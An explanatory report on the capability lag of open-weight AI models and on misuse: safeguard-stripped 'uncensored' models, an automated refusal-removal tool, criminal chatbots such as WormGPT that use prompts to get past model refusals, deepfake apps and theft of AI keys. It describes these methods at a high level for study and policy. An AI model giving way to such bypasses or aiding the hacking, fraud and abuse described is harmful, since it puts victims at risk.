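A single test can't measure the lag for long, because good models soon get nearly every question right and their scores no longer show which is better. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes a school mathematics test on which GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

CAISI therefore combines 15 tests using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

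P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. If θ is 2.3 higher than δ, the odds of success are ten to one, or about 91%. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of all 35 models, which lets it compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about level in overall ability with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking, it was about level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

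The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works similarly but also estimates how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had been 3.5 months behind on average since the start of 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months since January.

This doesn't show that the lag grew, because four months is well within the earlier interval and Epoch AI had changed its method. In October it measured how long open models had taken to reach each score on the index, then averaged over the scores. By May it was calculating the lag for each day, as the time since the best open model's level was first reached, and averaging over the days.

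Both of Epoch AI's averages favor open models in close cases. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated every score many times for the May figure, using random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If it had required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

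The uncertainty is large. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored 151.6, with an interval from about 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 (August 2025), at 150, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), at 158. Comparing two models within the same recalculation reduces the uncertainty, because many of the errors affect both.

Estimates of the lag for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, vary with the method used. Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, which would mean there was briefly no lag, although Llama scored two points lower on the index itself. Raschka puts it 71 days behind, counting from the release of GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, which uses new tests for each period because old ones become too easy, finds that open models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's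 release.

### Why the choice of tests changes the answer

The company Artificial Analysis publishes another popular index, which weights its tests by hand. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) compared this index with the ECI the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and put K3 about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. K3 was very good at coding, but on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Both estimates can be right for the abilities their indexes cover.

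Raschka uses a different Artificial Analysis index, which keeps one scale over several years. K3 was 95 days behind on this index when its weights came out. By 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. It was 93 days behind.

A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found longer lags. It measured how long open models had taken to reach each five-point step on a benchmark, which gave about 110 usable lags. Recent lags were four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones.

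Part of the difference from Raschka's figures comes from counting every step. Suppose closed models pass 40% on a test in January, 50% in April and 60% in July, and the first open model to pass any of these marks scores 62% in October. It is three months behind at the highest mark, but six months behind at the middle one and nine at the lowest, for an average of six. The three-month figure measures how old the best open model's level is, while the six-month average better describes how long people had to wait for each improvement.

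Another kind of index measures the length of the tasks a model can handle. The research non-profit METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, calculated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's results in September 2026. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

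Lyptus Research applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks and found that open models lagged the best closed models by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of task that models could handle had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

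The number of tokens a model may use can matter more than the model's age. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the recent rate of progress, models would take about ten months to improve that much. An attacker with an older open model and a large token budget may therefore do better than one who uses the newest closed model with few tokens.

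Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, gives the most recent estimate for hacking. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In September, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of about seven months on a very different skill, working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

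| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since 2023 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Public tests; private tests | 4–6; 8–10 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall; hacking | 6; 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks; long attacks | 4; 7 |
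| *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index; on the ECI | 1.5; 4.4–5.3 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a long-run Artificial Analysis index | 3 |

It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The 17-benchmark comparison found that it was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk, from six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. Both findings could be right, since they cover different skills, but the estimates are too rough to be sure of either trend.

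### Chinese and American models

The lag between Chinese and American models is different from the lag between open and closed ones, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. Epoch AI found that, from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of its index was American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

That is about twice the lag it found for open models over nearly the same period. The main reason is probably that Meta's Llama models kept the open lag short until mid-2024, while Chinese developers were much further behind. In the 17-benchmark comparison, counting only Chinese open models makes the lag notably longer before Llama 3.1 but barely changes it afterward.

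Since then, Chinese developers have made most of the best open models, so the two lags have become nearly the same. The best American open model is now behind the best Chinese one. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, almost twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro.

### Which way the errors go

Developers can make a lag look shorter than it is by training their models for well-known tests, or by failing to remove the test questions from their training data. Open models fall further behind on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their developers do more of this. CAISI found a clear example with GLM-5.2. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing faults in real software, it scored 75%, about six points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42%, compared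 with 78% for GPT-5.5.

Z.AI had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which would have put it two months behind at most. On PortBench, CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was over four months old. PortBench may be harder, and harder tests show larger differences between good models. But Z.AI's claim doesn't hold for programming in general.

Private tests also have biases, which tend to make the lag look too long. People who run these tests often avoid a Chinese developer's own service because they don't want to send it the questions. They use other hosts instead, where a faulty set-up can make an open model perform worse than it should. Closed developers have also had some contact with supposedly private tests, such as OpenAI's access to FrontierMath.

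CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running the downloaded weights on its own servers and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.AI's published results. It still found an overall lag of six months, so poor hosting can't fully explain the longer estimates.

The effort testers put in can bias a result either way. AISI didn't tune its set-up for open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. *On Kimi K3* (2026) points out that Moonshot ran all of K3's published tests at maximum effort, typically using many more tokens than the closed models did in similar tests. The paper estimates that K3 was at least four months behind, and most likely six.

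Missing results can also distort the measured lag. It looks too long if nobody has tested the first open model to reach a score, and too short if the untested model is the first closed one. When Epoch AI published its October 2025 figure, it didn't have enough results to rate OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2, so the most recent lag probably looked longer than it was.

Luck is a less obvious source of bias, and it makes the lag between closed and open models look too long. Every test score is partly luck, and the first model to pass a mark is more likely than others to have been lucky. Most testers run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at a lucky early pass.

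Unreleased models make the lag look too short if it is meant to run from when a capability first existed. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not to the final version. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it to selected organisations, but did not launch a similar model, Claude Fable 5, for general use until 9 June.

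Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated, complete cyberattack tools on its own. They found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, so the lag for this ability depends on which date one starts from:

| Starting date | Lag |
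|---|---|
| First use by Anthropic's staff, 24 February | 6.0 months |
| Announcement and limited release, 7 April | 4.6 months |
| General release of Fable 5, 9 June | 2.5 months |

A model can build such tools without being as good at it as Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues also work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI. Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release.

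The biases that make the lag look too short seem stronger than those that make it look too long. For general ability in mid-2026, about six months is more believable than the headline figures of three or four. CAISI found a lag of about six months by running the weights itself, and Epoch AI gets the same result with its stricter rule. Raschka's estimate of three months for K3.1 Pro is probably too short as well. The earlier K3 was about two months further behind on the ECI than on Raschka's index, and a similar correction would put K3.1 Pro about five months behind in early December.

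### The further wait for ordinary hardware

The models that set these records are too big for most people to run. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. This is the relevant lag for someone who wants to run a model at home, where no hosting company can see how they use it. This finding is older than most of the others here.

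Mozilla's September 2026 report suggests that the difference is still large. According to Tom's Hardware, the report found that the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top on a general index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored about 23 points below. Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months applies only to models running on a provider's hardware, so anyone limited to their own machine has to wait longer.

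### Forecasts and sudden jumps

A backward-looking lag does not change when a closed model suddenly jumps ahead. The best open model still matches the same older model, though open models now have much further to go to reach the frontier. AISI gives this warning about its own results, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before them.

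*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* extended trend lines in July 2026 to forecast when Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score. Its forecast was March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The forecast wait is about twice K3's backward-looking lag on the same index.

Open models may have reached Mythos Preview's level sooner than forecast. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 in November, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. Fable 5's ECI score is only about a point below the estimate for Mythos Preview. But K3 had looked better on Raschka's index than on the ECI, so this doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

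Projections from trend lines differ widely on whether open models will catch up completely. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, a lag of 4.4 months would disappear in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI.

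Dborin's *Prediction* used open models' shrinking lag on an Artificial Analysis index to predict that one would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind the frontier.

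## Open-weight models with their safeguards removed

Anyone with a model's weights can remove the refusals its developer trained into it and then share the result. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious. Hugging Face now hosts thousands of these modified models, often labelled "uncensored".

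Removing a model's refusals makes it more willing to comply but doesn't give it new knowledge. A developer can therefore limit what a modified version can do by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot AI tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite evidence that this filtering resists misuse better than other methods, but they consider protections for open-weight models immature overall. Casper and colleagues say filtering works best when it covers a whole field of science. Nobody yet knows how well it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

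Most modified models work as labelled. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones. The modified models complied at least partly with 80% of the requests, and the ordinary ones with 19%. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports that two modified models tested by Tech Against Terrorism complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism.

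Removing a model's safeguards helps someone with bad intentions less than it appears from the numbers, because ordinary models are not very strict. Across all 27 models that Tech Against Terrorism tested, compliance was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. A model that complies can still give a wrong answer. Many modified models have only 3 to 8 billion weights, so they run on home computers but are far less capable than frontier models.

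### Makers and copiers

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) traced how these models get from the people who modify them to the people who build with them. It searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, which dated from January 2024 to early March 2026.

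| What GPT-5 found | Number |
|---|---|
| Original modified models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of modified models | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False matches | 5,367 |

GPT-5 made its decisions in a single pass and no person checked them, so nobody knows how many are wrong. The numbers are also counts of uploads, and two uploads may contain the same weights.

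Making modified models and making compressed copies of them are mostly separate activities. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original modified model and at least 1,011 had published compressed copies, but only 24% of the makers also made copies. Most makers (61%) published only one model. Copying was far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of all the copies and the largest making 36%.

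The accounts that copy the most modified models don't appear to coordinate with the people who make them. They take whatever is public and use partly automated systems to convert it into formats that run on ordinary computers. The largest account takes requests from users and has had about 3,000 public discussions about those requests. Another runs a general conversion service that has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and only 364 of its uploads are in the study's count of copies.

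People who remove safeguards seem to choose popular models, much as makers of ordinary derivatives do. Chinese models made up 1% of new uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have stayed near half since then. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for most of the rise. 10a Labs found no sign that people choose Chinese models because they are Chinese.

### Why deleting an upload rarely removes a model

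A modified model has a good chance of outlasting its original upload because other people post compressed copies of it. If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies remain under those people's accounts, and often in a separate registry that Hugging Face doesn't control.

Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but popular models have far more than the rest. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 models, an average of more than nine each. Everyone else's models had about 1.9 copies each on average, and some presumably had none, so deleting an obscure model may well remove it from public view.

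10a Labs calls the copiers the narrowest point in the supply, since action against three accounts would affect half of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, 936 of which were in the count. Its disappearance could have tested this claim, but 10a Labs reports no follow-up search showing how many of these models survive elsewhere as further copies, only that they do. Compressing a model is routine, so another account could replace most of the lost copies as long as the originals were still online.

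Hugging Face has deleted too few of these models to show how well deletion would work. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others. In July it was hosting more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the creator of a popular tool for removing safeguards is already preparing for stricter enforcement and wants the tool to stay available if hosting sites start taking such models down.

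### What happened when software automated the work

Removing a model's refusals usually took some knowledge of how the model works internally until late 2025, when a tool automated the job. Its sudden arrival created a natural experiment, in which researchers can compare what happened before and after a change they didn't make.

Makers published about 89 original modified models a month over 22 months, then about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts that had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055, though this running total can only go up.

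The timing is good evidence that the tool caused much of the increase. No model from October 2025 carried its label, but 132 did in November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. This implies that makers produced about 106 other originals without the tool, slightly more than the earlier monthly average. The tool therefore seems to have added models rather than replaced older methods.

The tool probably didn't cause the whole increase. An average over 22 months doesn't show any growth within them, so a comparison with the last few months before the tool would be fairer. In early 2026, about 46% of new originals didn't carry the tool's label. At 338 new originals a month, that is over 150 a month, well above the old average of 89. Some makers may have used the tool without mentioning it, since 21% of all originals have no information about the method. Others may have had more new open-weight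 models to work on.

Someone who wants a version of a model that doesn't refuse needs only one, so extra versions of the same model add very little, even if they make the supply look much larger. Versions of different models do add variety, and one account used the tool on models from 72 families in 79 days.

The speed of removal may matter more. In a Financial Times investigation carried by the Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the tool's creator described removing the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Open models take months to catch up with closed ones, so another 90 minutes adds almost nothing to the wait for a capable model that doesn't refuse.

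10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a modified model. People published about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the removal tool came out, so the tool can't have caused the initial speed-up.

10a Labs thinks easier installation explains the growth better. By around that time, a popular program for running models at home could download and start one with a single command. The descriptions of 43% of the applications mention this program, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of modified models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because the program offers it by default.

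This is fairly convincing evidence that easy installation affects which modified model a programmer picks, but weaker evidence that it led more people to build such applications. AI coding assistants also improved during 2025, which made any kind of software easier to publish, and the open models got better. If the number of new applications using ordinary open models through the same program grew just as fast, the increase in applications using modified models would reflect the general popularity of running models at home.

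The comparison also can't rule out that the removal tool affects applications, because the data end about four months after the tool's release and programmers may take longer than that to adopt new models.

### Why two studies count different numbers of models

A keyword search misses models whose descriptions don't mention that they lack safeguards. To find these models, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, built a graph linking each model or dataset to the models and datasets it was made from. Tracing these links can reveal that a model with an uninformative description was trained on a dataset full of harmful text.

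The team labelled 2,436 models and 171 datasets using their descriptions, then trained a neural network to label the rest. For each point v, the network combines information from the neighbouring points u:

h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) × W × h(u), summed over every neighbour u of v

Here h(u) is a list of numbers representing u's description and origins, W is a grid of numbers learned in training, and α(v,u) is the share of attention that u gets. The shares for each point add up to 1. A final step turns h′(v) into the probability that a model lacks safeguards.

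Of 17,104 models collected by July 2025, the network picked out 11,598. It classified 98.9% of the labelled models correctly, compared with 74.2% for a keyword search. But the labelled models were fairly clear cases, such as those tagged "uncensored" and those from organisations that described their safety training, so the network probably made more mistakes on the rest. The team also tested harmful prompts on 84 models classed as lacking safeguards and 22 classed as having them. On average, models in the first group answered 69% of the prompts without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for the second group.

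| Study | Data up to | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598, of which 8,647 are compressed |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Uploads with any of a list of keywords, including "roleplay" | 8,608, over half in a format for home computers |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Models from which someone deliberately removed safeguards, since January 2024 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |

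Most of the difference between 11,598 and 3,471 comes from compressed copies. Without them, Lin and colleagues' total falls to 2,951. That figure still includes merges, which 10a Labs counted separately, and models that never had safeguards to remove, such as Mistral AI's original Mistral 7B. 10a Labs' total includes roughly 1,500 originals from the months after the removal tool came out, which Lin and colleagues' count was too early to include.

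These definitions suit different questions. Mistral 7B belongs in a count of models that will answer harmful requests, but not in an estimate of how many people are removing safeguards, which should also leave out the copies. WYSU's count of over 6,000 models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, covers only those labelled with one removal method.

A third (3,826) of the models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other hosting platforms. This makes the models harder to remove, but it is weak evidence of demand because smaller platforms often copy models from Hugging Face to fill out their catalogues.

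### What the underground forums contained

Lin and colleagues also checked three underground forums where people trade hacking tools and stolen data. They identified 32 listings, out of 16,106, that involved models without safeguards. Twenty promoted finished applications, mostly for erotic role-play, writing malicious code or hacking. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private equivalent of the criminal chatbots that others sell, and some shared scripts.

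The 12 sets of instructions are the more important finding, because they show people sharing a misuse method together with the models it needs. A reader who follows them doesn't have to pay or trust a seller. But the search found only 32 listings, and we can't tell from them how many people read them, got the software working or committed a crime with it. The search may have missed many others, since it relied on the names of known models and couldn't include private chats. Sellers may also lie about which model they use.

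### Lawful uses

Defenders of modified models argue that most people use them for lawful purposes. Security testers need to imitate attackers, which ordinary models often refuse to help with. Novelists may want scenes that a cautious model won't write. The removal tool's creator compares AI models to search engines and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask.

There is some commercial demand too. In September 2026, SC Media described a new service, marketed to security testers, that lets customers use a modified version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 through a browser. Some security firms value tools like this, while others prefer to fine-tune models themselves. The service had no robust identity checks, so it couldn't reliably keep attackers out. It gives customers access to a model far too large to run on a home computer, but the host can see what they ask.

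10a Labs' results partly support both sides. GPT-5 classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, and security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

The study had no category for harmless applications, so it had to class even a document reader as malicious or ambiguous. Many of the ambiguous applications may therefore be harmless. The malicious category is also broad. It covers fraud, hacking and malware, as well as content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include legal adult fiction.

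Lin and colleagues got a much lower figure. They reviewed 229 GitHub applications by hand and judged 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were classed as "not safe for work". Eleven were for role-play, including one that imitated Hitler, and three were for storytelling. Their broader definition of a model without safeguards probably brought in a larger number of ordinary applications, including some built on Mistral 7B, which would lower the malicious share.

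Misuse appeared more common on websites than in the code on GitHub. Of the 52 web applications that Lin and colleagues confirmed were using such models, 43 offered sexual role-play or storytelling, or help with hacking and malicious code. Of the 37 role-play sites, 29 had characters that users could steer into sexual content about children. The team had searched for sites that advertise uncensored services, so the sample was bound to overrepresent misuse.

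Most of the applications are probably lawful or ambiguous, but that doesn't establish that most use is, since a program that nobody runs counts as much as one with thousands of users. The 1,643 applications averaged about seven "stars" each (GitHub's equivalent of likes), so few people may use most of them. Criminals can also type requests straight into a model without any application. Still, if GPT-5 sorted the applications roughly correctly, 10a Labs has shown that people have openly published several hundred programs meant for harm.

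### What downloads measure

Download counts seem to offer a way around this problem. The removal tool's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads for the 8,608 uploads in that study, although counts were missing for about a tenth of the uploads. By comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

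As with ordinary models, repeated downloads by the same person or automated system inflate the count. It can also be too low, because one person can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. The count also excludes copies from other registries or from a friend's disk.

The total number of downloads depends heavily on which models a study includes. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. Seven ordinary models from Mistral AI and EleutherAI account for about 73 million of these, or 40%. Many of the people who downloaded those seven were probably not looking for models without safeguards.

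Download counts don't clearly show how much the compressed copies matter, probably because the labels identifying them are too unreliable. Sokhansanj found that models labelled as compressed made up 47.5% of the uploads but only 10.1% of the downloads, which suggests that copiers matter less than 10a Labs believes. But in the same data, the largest copier alone accounted for 21.5% of downloads, and 10a Labs found that this account mainly publishes compressed copies.

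Even an exact count of users wouldn't show what they asked, whether the answers were correct, or whether anyone acted on them. The evidence of misuse of models that run on people's own machines is mostly anecdotal. WYSU mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended the removal tool to another user who wanted to make scam calls. *Guardrails Under Test* counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, but does not say whether any involved a modified model.

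## How methods of misuse spread among users and criminals

Someone who hears of a way to misuse AI still has to try it, get it to work and usually repeat it before it does much damage. Reports of misuse often merge these steps, so a headline about criminals "using" a model may rest on a few forum posts. There are four stages to keep apart:

1. Talk: people discuss a method, advertise it or ask for it.
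2. Attempts: someone tries it.
3. Regular use: people come to rely on it.
4. Successful harm: a victim loses money, data, privacy or something else that matters.

By 25 June 2026, nine days after GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals, a security consultant said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Axios also reported that in August the security firm Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

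Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case, investigated by Google's incident responders, that clearly belongs to the fourth stage. An attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other people's credentials (passwords and access keys) in under six hours.

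AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike of an 89% rise in "AI-enabled" operations in a year. A count of operations doesn't show how many succeeded, or whether any succeeded because of AI.

### Sexual deepfakes, from a forum to an app

The word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user who, in late 2017, began posting pornographic videos with famous actresses' faces on other women's bodies. A community formed around the posts, and in January 2018 one member released a desktop program that handled the whole face-swapping process. Reddit banned the community the following month, but by then many people had the program, and volunteers kept developing similar software on GitHub. Making a video still took hours and required many pictures of the victim and a good graphics card.

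*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how that changed in 2022. In August, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training data included pornography and images of child sexual abuse. It came with a licence that nobody could enforce and a filter that users could switch off. At first people mostly made images of celebrities. In September a new technique let users teach the model a particular face from three to five photographs, so anyone with a few pictures online became a possible target.

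Volunteers trained versions of the released models on more pornography and added ready-made settings and simple interfaces. Dozens of "nudifier" apps now let people with no technical skill make fake nude images in minutes. A few companies train the underlying models, a larger number of people modify them, and far more people use the apps. Only the first two groups need to know much about how the models work. The settings, interfaces and apps therefore did as much as the models' original release to bring the method to ordinary users.

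Use turns into harm much more easily with sexual deepfakes than with hacking, because the victim has no defences to get past and making the image is already a violation. The usual figures still measure different stages, however. The research company Graphika found that 34 providers of such images had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, but some visitors were presumably only curious. Reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, but these also cover other material, such as guides to grooming children.

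The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, comes closest to counting harm. It found 3,440 photorealistic AI videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Both numbers depend on how hard the charity looked, but a better search is unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

### How much developers' choices matter

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers can foresee this misuse and do much to limit it. They counted how often ten families of open-weight video models, each with over 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, came up in general and pornographic communities. Alibaba's Wan2.x accounted for 16% of the search results on three general Reddit forums and 40% on three pornographic ones.

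The pattern is less clear elsewhere. On Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models that make pornography, Wan2.x accounted for 91% of ordinary videos and 94% of pornographic ones, so it was simply the most popular model for both. Two of the four families the paper singles out, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, were over-represented in pornography on only one of three measures. The paper also relies on the assumption that people use the same models for pornography in general as for images of real people made without their consent.

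Stable Diffusion gives better evidence because one company released versions trained with and without pornography. Kamachee and colleagues counted the derivatives of each on Civitai.

| Version | First release | Training data | Derivatives tagged as adult | Adult derivatives per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August 2022 | Barely filtered | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x | November 2022 | Adult content filtered out | 186 | 20 |
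| XL | July 2023 | Apparently unfiltered again | 19,015 | 69 |

Version 2 has about 200 times fewer adult derivatives than version 1. But it also has about 80 times fewer derivatives of other kinds (roughly 930 against 76,000, inferred from the last column), so most of the drop came from people abandoning version 2 for every purpose. Some left because of the filtering, judging by complaints on Reddit, while others disliked how it drew celebrities or imitated artists. The fall from 49 to 20 is a fairer measure of how filtering changed the mix of uses, and it is still large. Stability AI seems to have gone back to unfiltered data after the complaints, which suggests that filtering hurts a developer commercially when users can easily switch to another model.

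A developer can also filter badly. Alibaba's technical report on Wan covers filtering in one sentence, and the model still became popular for pornography. None of the ten developers reported testing what its model could do after being fine-tuned for harm.

Keeping a model closed helps only if the service has working safeguards. OpenAI put filters and account checks on its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it to make sexual images of real people. xAI's Grok is closed too, but in late December 2025 users of its image editor were producing up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

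Platforms decide how easily people find the modified models. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users saved more than 5,000 of these and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. A determined user could therefore still get the models. The ban probably had more effect on people who would have come across one on Civitai but would not search for it elsewhere.

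### Criminal chatbots and copied names

Criminals began selling their own chatbots in 2023. The best known was WormGPT, which its makers advertised for writing fraudulent emails and malicious code. They closed it that August after press attention, but other sellers kept using the name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found two products called WormGPT that ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral AI's Mixtral, with added instructions to get past the models' refusals.

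Many criminal AI services seem to be repackaged versions of existing models. *Malla*, a 2024 study by researchers at Indiana University, examined 212 criminal AI services and projects and traced them to only eight underlying models. It also recovered 182 prompts that the services' makers used to get around the safeguards of public models. Buyers were mostly paying for the packaging, so a new name on a forum is weak evidence that criminals can do anything new. Because the services share models, a provider that blocks one prompt may disable several of them at once.

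Some sellers also teach buyers how to misuse AI. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had taken customers' access keys for its AI service, written software to get round the safeguards, and sold access. By Microsoft's account, the group also gave buyers detailed instructions for making harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities. Buyers therefore didn't have to find a key or work out a prompt themselves. Other instructions are free, such as the guides to building a private criminal chatbot that Lin and colleagues found on underground forums. Axios reports that some hackers got instructions for bypassing GLM-5.2's limits from the model itself.

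### Stolen and resold access

Google's threat analysts say the price of the best models, and of the computing to run them, is among the main barriers for criminals who want to use AI. Criminals can avoid these costs by stealing someone else's access. The security company VulnCheck runs decoy servers that record what attackers look for, and it first saw them looking for AI keys in May 2026. By November it had recorded 1,756 attempts from 406 internet addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026). Attackers looked for OpenAI keys 1,085 times and Anthropic keys 778 times, sometimes both in the same attempt.

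Attackers also began looking for AI keys sooner after they started exploiting a software flaw. They had exploited some older flaws for months before anyone used them to look for AI keys, but with most flaws first exploited after mid-2026, the search began within days or weeks. Attackers seem to have moved from trying this method to routinely including AI keys in their searches. These searches are still a small part of credential theft. VulnCheck recorded about 99,000 requests for credentials of all kinds in October alone.

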